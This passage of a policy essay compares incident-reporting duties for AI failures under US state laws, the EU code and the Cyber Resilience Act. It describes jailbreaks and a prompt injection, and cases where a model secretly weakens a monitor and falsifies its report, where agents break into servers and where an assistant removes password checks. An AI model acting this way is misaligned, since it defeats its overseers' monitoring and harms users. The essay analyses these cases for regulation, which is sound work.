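3. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

Manufacturers report once, through a shared platform, to both a national computer security team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The time limit for reporting starts when an initial assessment gives the manufacturer "a reasonable degree of certainty", according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2026). The platform does not yet record that moment for exploited vulnerabilities, so manufacturers have to document it themselves.

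Many models fall outside the Act because they do not meet its definition of a product. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* summarises guidance, finalised by the Commission in July 2026, that the Act covers apps customers install but not software they only access remotely. The Act therefore probably does not cover a chatbot on a website, but it does cover the payments company's coding assistant if programmers install it on their computers. It may also cover the servers behind the assistant, because it applies to a product together with its remote data processing, as CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* explains.

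A jailbreak will rarely count as an actively exploited vulnerability, even in a covered product. The Act's preamble describes such a vulnerability as a case where a security breach has resulted from "a malicious actor making use of a flaw" in a product. It exempts flaws found through good-faith testing, so a researcher's jailbreak does not qualify. The criminal who attacked the shipping lines is a malicious actor, but the breach resulted most directly from the flaw in the shipping program. If the criminal had jailbroken the assistant first, a regulator could argue that the jailbreak also contributed. But the regulator would have to treat a failed refusal as a product flaw, and many companies dispute that it is one.

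A prompt injection fits the definition much better. The stranger who hid an instruction in the library's documentation exploited the assistant itself, and the breach exposed a user's private code. CMS's *AI in every product* attributes such weaknesses mainly to how a company builds a model into its product. On that view, the product's manufacturer should report the attack even if another firm supplied the model.

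A misaligned act is unlikely to count as an actively exploited vulnerability, because it has no malicious actor behind it unless the law comes to treat the model as one. It could still be a severe incident, which the preamble describes as one that affects how a manufacturer develops, produces or maintains its products in a way that could increase users' risk. The preamble's example involves an attacker, but its description doesn't require one. If a model planted a weakness in software about to go on sale, the manufacturer might therefore have to report it. Compass Security advises that events confined to internal environments matter only if they could compromise devices in real use.

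### Three incidents under five sets of rules

Suppose that a large developer operates in all three states, has signed the EU code and sells an installed coding assistant in Europe. At 9 a.m. on Monday 11 January 2027, it learns of three incidents:

- A researcher has found a universal jailbreak that unlocks nearly all the hacking help the assistant is meant to refuse. There is no known victim.
- A criminal has used the assistant to find a flaw in the shipping program and break into several European shipping lines. The criminal chose the targets and approved each step. The attack cost $20 million, and nobody was hurt.
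- An unreleased model, working on the developer's own code, has secretly weakened a program that monitors other models and falsified its report to hide this. It was not being tested for deception, and the altered program never left the company.

The developer tells the shipping program's maker about the flaw the same morning.

| Rules | Universal jailbreak | Criminal intrusion | Internal sabotage |
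|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No report | No report | Report to the Office of Emergency Services by 26 January |
| New York RAISE Act | No report | No report | Report to the office in the Department of Financial Services by 9 a.m. on 14 January |
| Illinois SB 315 | No report | No report | Report to the emergency management agency and attorney general by 9 a.m. on 14 January |
| EU Code of Practice | No report | Report to the AI Office and any relevant national authority by 16 January | Probably no report |
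| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No mandatory report | The shipping program's maker warns the national security team and ENISA by 9 a.m. on 12 January and sends full details by 9 a.m. on 14 January | Probably no report |

The developer would therefore have to report the sabotage to three American states but probably not to the EU. It would have to report the intrusion to the EU but to none of the states. Nobody would have to report the jailbreak, though the developer or the researcher could choose to.

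The state entries for sabotage assume that the model's conduct shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Secretly disabling a monitor is a strong case, but the developer is the first to judge whether the conduct shows such a risk, and it has an interest in the answer. If the model had instead weakened an ordinary product and hidden the change, the state definitions might not apply, because the model would not have undermined the developer's controls or monitoring. If it had copied its own weights out of secure storage, the EU code's five-day deadline would apply.

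The intrusion would have to be more than 50 times as costly to reach the states' $1 billion threshold, and even then it might be excluded because the criminal closely supervised the assistant. In the EU, the deadline would drop to two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The assistant's developer and the shipping program's maker would file separate reports, which makes sense because the developer can close the criminal's account and the maker can issue the patch.

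### Where a single deadline works

A single deadline for first reports makes sense for all three meanings, because a developer may not yet know what kind of failure it faces. When Hugging Face disclosed its breach, it didn't know which model was responsible. If the deadline had depended on the cause, nobody could have known which deadline applied. The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois are manageable because a first report needs little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. The developer can correct the report later.

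The EU code sets different reporting deadlines for different kinds of harm, and the harm is usually visible before its cause. When an incident causes more than one kind of harm, the developer can meet the earliest deadline.

California's 15-day reporting deadline is harder to justify for a deceptive model. Other copies of the model may be doing the same thing, and OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers within a week of OpenAI restarting its tests. The 24-hour deadline applies only when somebody is in imminent physical danger.

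Even with a shared deadline, officials could ask for proof after a theft that the security hole is closed, and for a new audit after sabotage. They also need to warn other developers. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records laws and plan to publish only anonymised annual summaries, so a developer whose model behaves similarly may not hear about the problem in time. California and Illinois may forward reports to other parts of government, but their laws don't set up a way to warn other developers.

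### When the harm threshold is too high

The states' threshold works worst for stolen weights. If thieves copied the developer's weights on 11 January and nobody was hurt, the EU code would require the developer to report the theft by 16 January, but none of the three states would require a report. If someone used the stolen model in June to attack a hospital and injured a patient, the states' deadlines would start only then, five months after the theft. They might never start, because the thieves would run the model on their own machines and the developer may not learn that it was involved.

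Oddly, the threshold also makes a theft reportable if it leads to one broken arm but not if it leads to $900 million in losses and no injuries.

One reason to require some harm is that if every unauthorised login to a server counted, officials would receive many trivial reports and might miss the important ones. But confirmed copying of a frontier model's weights is serious enough to report by itself, since the developer can't get the copy back. An early report would also give police a better chance of tracing the thieves and defenders time to prepare. New York's original wording would have covered such copying.

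Near misses, such as Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project, pose a similar problem. The EU code defines a near miss as a case where a serious incident could have happened but didn't, and it calls for data on near misses only as part of a report on an actual serious incident. The state laws partly fill this gap by requiring large developers to send officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. These summaries could mention a near miss, but they are too infrequent to serve as a warning.

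A duty to report every universal jailbreak would be too broad. FAR.AI found hundreds against Grok 4.5 alone, many of them variants of the same tricks. Lawmakers could instead require a report when a jailbreak gives the public access to an ability that the developer's own tests rate as highly dangerous and that attackers can't easily get elsewhere. The developer would need separate evidence that the safeguards had failed and that the unlocked ability provided real uplift, but it would not need evidence that anyone had been harmed.

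## Why the meanings are merged, and whether they should be

The EU code and the state laws keep the three meanings apart, so merging them isn't inevitable. The powers that agencies already hold explain the most serious case of officials merging them better than the obvious explanation, shared vocabulary.

### Shared words and shared teams

People use "red-teaming", "security" and "vulnerability" for all three meanings, which makes the meanings easy to confuse. Two days after President Trump signed the June 2026 order on testing, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, spoke about it at a conference. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports his concern about "cyber weapons" such as Mythos. That concern treats the model as an attack tool, but anyone who read only the headline would think that the models themselves needed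 protection. The article also confuses the clearinghouse with the order's separate scheme for testing models, because it describes the clearinghouse as a way for AI companies to have their own systems scanned before release.

Even experts with a written definition can disagree about what "vulnerability" means. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. The survey used yet another meaning of "vulnerability", which was how exposed and sensitive a group of people or companies is to a risk. One participant complained that others had rated AI users as highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems because users suffer the harm, although developers and deploying firms are the ones exposed to the attack.

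But a shared word doesn't have to lead to a wrong decision. In NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), CAISI used "security" for both hijacked and misaligned agents but listed them separately.

Shared testing teams are a weaker explanation for why the meanings are merged. UK AISI tests safeguards, hacking ability and alignment, yet it reported the Zero Energy results and the July 2026 misconduct separately. Having alignment researchers on staff probably helped it investigate what its hacking test had revealed. In the Fable 5 case, the order came from the Commerce Department's export bureau, whose head told Congress that analysing the model was CAISI's job.

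### Existing powers and measurable thresholds

In the Fable 5 case, the Commerce Department could restrict exports, but officials cited no power to order a better filter. They restricted exports, although that remedy suited a different problem.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic may be a similar case. Stassis reports that the government labelled the company a supply chain risk because it had restricted the military's use of its models. The label suggests that a supplier's product is unsafe to rely on, but the dispute was about how the military could use Anthropic's models. Officials may also have wanted to pressure Anthropic, though David Sacks denied this motive for the export order. If so, their legal powers explain only their choice of method.

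Capability thresholds help explain why rules leave out misalignment better than why they confuse it with other meanings of vulnerability. A hacking benchmark produces a score that lawmakers can put in a rule, while a pass in an alignment test is weak evidence of good behaviour, so it is unsurprising that the June order used a cyber benchmark and ignored misalignment. But drafters can leave out a difficult test without confusing it with an easy one. Lawmakers can also address a model's behaviour without using a score. The EU code requires developers to assess what a model tends to do, and three states require reports of certain kinds of deception.

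### The renaming of the institutes

On 14 February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of its concerns. It also introduced a criminal misuse team and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. This emphasised criminals' use of models, but the minister, Peter Kyle, promised that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that risks might also come "from the models themselves".

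Critics expected a larger shift. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) described a turn towards defence and national security. But the UK institute's later work supports Kyle's position that untrustworthy models stayed within its remit after the name change. It investigated Mythos 5's misconduct in more detail than almost any other case.

In June 2025, the US renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name with neither "safety" nor "security" in it. Carvao (2025) saw this as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) partly supports this reading. It told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons, and mentioned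 covert malicious behaviour only in adversaries' AI systems. An American model that sabotaged its user's work would therefore not have been a stated priority.

Yet seven months later CAISI asked about misaligned models without limiting the question to foreign ones. The renaming may have influenced what the White House left out of the June 2026 order, but the difficulty of writing an alignment threshold would have led to the same omission. The order alone can't show which mattered more.

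### Languages with one word

Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) argues that this makes risk reviews, requirements documents and standards ambiguous, and proposes a separate Chinese term for security.

The ambiguity has affected at least one official text. China's 2025 standard for generative AI services came with an English title that calls its contents "basic security requirements". In CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), American translators chose "safety" instead, because the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. An English-speaking official who saw only one title could misunderstand what Chinese companies have to test.

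A translation can also make two countries seem to agree. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge whose English version promised "AI safety and security". A Carnegie researcher took it as a sign of consensus on preventing catastrophic risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes this, citing the 2025 standard, which ten of the companies helped to write. The standard's red-teaming uses a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values". A model could pass by refusing to discuss Taiwan's democracy, which is no evidence of whether it would sabotage its user's work.

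However, the standard is a different document from the pledge, and other Chinese texts do address loss of control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a framework that divides risks into three groups. The framework's first version put attacks on models under the technology's inherent risks, help with weapons under its applications, and AI beyond human control under its indirect effects. That version separated these dangers while using a single word for both safety and security.

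German also has one word for safety and security, *Sicherheit*. The European Commission's *Bericht über die Auswirkungen künstlicher Intelligenz* (2020) uses it in its full title where the English version has "safety". The document was a report, so the word choice did not change anyone's legal duties. The legal site datenrecht.ch avoids the ambiguity by leaving "Safety and Security" in English when it describes the EU code.

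Nuclear regulators have faced the same difficulty for longer. *Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* gives Hindi and Uzbek as examples of languages with one word for both safety and security, but adds that people often misuse the two terms in languages that have both. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, publishes a joint glossary, which explains, for instance, that "detection" can mean an instrument picking up radiation in safety work and discovering a security event in security work. A second word would help Chinese and German drafters, but officials in Washington still confused a model's defences with its abilities even though English has both words.

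### The case for joint treatment

One failure can lead to another, as in the Hugging Face breach, and a regulator responsible for only one step may miss the rest. Lin and colleagues give the example of an attacker who hijacks a self-driving car and makes it crash. The order can also be reversed, because a model that training has made too trusting is easier to manipulate. A fix for one weakness may also create another. A single office that sees the whole sequence can check whether the retraining that stopped a jailbreak also changed how the model behaves with honest users.

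Separate regimes can also leave gaps. Leal (2025), in *Security methods, safety goals*, warns that a security team may measure only breaches and overlook a deceptive agent, while a safety team may write impressive policies for a chatbot that fails against the first competent jailbreak. He tested 24 models configured as business chatbots with identical guardrails, and attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from a few per cent to well over 60%. A boundary can also seem artificial to people outside the agency that drew it. CAISI's request excluded the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) still proposed a framework for deciding who gets access to advanced cyber abilities.

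Attackers' methods are useful for alignment audits as well as for finding jailbreaks. A good red-teamer looks for situations where a system fails, and an audit needs those too, including tasks that a model can finish only by breaking a rule. But the method has to change. To expose the assistant's habit of removing password checks, an auditor would need to give it an ordinary job with a difficult speed target rather than a hostile prompt.

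The most persuasive argument for treating the meanings together is that limiting an agent's access reduces the damage whether a stranger has hijacked it, its training was faulty or it has made a mistake. The Future of Life Institute (2026) calls a misaligned agent with legitimate access a "synthetic insider threat". Defences at the edge of a network don't stop such an agent, because it is already inside, and it can collect data and passwords through steps that each look permitted. Security staff already know how to limit an insider's access, as noted in the proposal to treat models as insider risks.

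Many of those who replied to CAISI want to build on this knowledge. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* found that the most common position, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was to extend existing security frameworks. Doing so would save money for large companies that already follow those frameworks, but others held this view too. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that basic cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

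### The case for separation

The same emergency measures can protect against more than one of these problems, but a different party usually has to make the lasting repair for each. A combined order addressed to the assistant's developer would therefore leave the shipping lines exposed.

Different kinds of vulnerability also need different degrees of secrecy, since an embargo suits a jailbreak better than it suits a model's own misconduct. Lin and colleagues note that openness about how a model works helps people find its faults but may show attackers where it is weak. Officials who pursue "AI security" as a single goal could miss that trade-off.

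The three meanings differ most in the evidence they require. One success proves a jailbreak, but showing uplift requires a comparison with other tools, and showing a tendency to misbehave requires many runs. Researchers at Princeton University told CAISI that an agent given the same task under identical conditions often produces different results, and so can be a threat without being misaligned. If the assistant removed the password check once in 20 runs, the company should limit the assistant's permissions immediately. But the developer would still have to find out whether the cause was inconsistency or overreach before deciding how to retrain the model.

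Merging can also make risk estimates less useful. One category in the experts' survey, "dangerous capabilities", covers harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents. Another, "weapons & cyberattacks", covers deliberate use of AI to do harm. Experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years, without new safeguards, at 21.5% for the first category and 21.0% for the second. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the two categories overlap. A government could not tell from the 21.5% figure whether to spend more on stopping criminals or on auditing models, although the survey's separate category for misalignment helps a little.

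### In the model or in the system

The survey's participants also disagreed about where a vulnerability is. Most considered the developers of general-purpose models highly responsible for nearly all the risks. One participant objected that the vulnerability is in the AI system (the model and the software around it) and that the firm deploying the system should manage it. Another thought prompt injection arises because models process all text alike, but that only safeguards outside the model could reduce it.

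*Building Trust* (2024) supports the objection with the example of a model that can generate unsafe images. If an application never uses the model to make images, the flaw is not a vulnerability in that application. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a workshop report, also defines vulnerabilities at the system level, but includes those that come from the model's mathematics.

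This disagreement is mostly about words when one company makes both the model and the application, because that company has to fix the problem either way. If different companies make them, it affects who has to fix the problem. The objector is largely right about the hidden instruction that made the assistant leak code, since the payments company could have restricted what the assistant sent out. The objection is weaker for the missing password check, because the payments company can catch the bad code but only the model's developer can change the model that keeps writing it.

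Calling prompt injection a safety problem rather than a security problem changes little if the same people receive the report and run the same tests. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* quotes Chris Sestito, who runs an AI security company, warning against rigid definitions. But the label matters when a legal duty depends on it. If the legal definition of "security incident" requires an attacker, a developer may not have to report a model that sabotages the company's own code. Officials also need to agree whether they are judging a model's defences or its abilities, because that determines whether they should ask for a better filter or restrict access.

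### One intake point

A government could keep the benefits of joint treatment by having one office receive every report and sort it before anyone chooses a remedy. The form would include questions about whether someone manipulated or stole the model, whether a person used it against somebody else's system, and whether it did harm that neither its developer nor its user wanted. People could answer yes to more than one question, or say they didn't know. All initial reports could have the same deadline, such as the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow, but the later steps would differ.

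| Meaning | What testers establish | Who needs to know, and when | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Whether the attack works repeatedly, and on which other models | Affected developers at once, and the public after a fix or on a set date | Stronger safeguards or security, then a new attempt to break them |
| Attack tool | Which flaw the attacker used, and how much the model added to other tools | The attacked software's maintainer at once, and the public once a patch is out or on a set date | A patch, plus limits on access if the uplift is real |
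| Untrustworthy model | How often it misbehaves in new scenarios when nobody is attacking | Firms that use the model at once, with some test scenarios kept private | Narrower permissions, then retraining and a new audit |

Amazon's report on Fable 5 would have gone in the first row, and Anthropic would have had to repair the filter. Restricting access would have required a separate finding that the jailbreak gave attackers real uplift, though a short pause while CAISI checked would still have been possible. Hugging Face's report would have started in the second row, because the company suspected a person using a model. Once OpenAI identified its own agents five days later, the office would have added the third row while work on the patches continued.

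The office would have weaknesses of its own. A collection of working jailbreaks and unpatched flaws would attract spies, so the office should keep only what it needs to sort reports and send sensitive details straight to whoever can fix the problem. Staff will also misfile some reports, so they should be able to change a report's category without restarting its deadlines. Sorting reports also can't give an agency new powers. If export control is still the only order available, officials may use it again regardless of the report's category, so lawmakers would also have to decide who can require a repair or an audit.

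In the US, CAISI is an obvious candidate because the Commerce Department already calls it industry's "primary point of contact" for testing commercial AI. But the department also expects it to resist burdensome foreign regulation and help the US dominate international standards. A foreign researcher with a damaging report about an American model might reasonably prefer an office without those duties.
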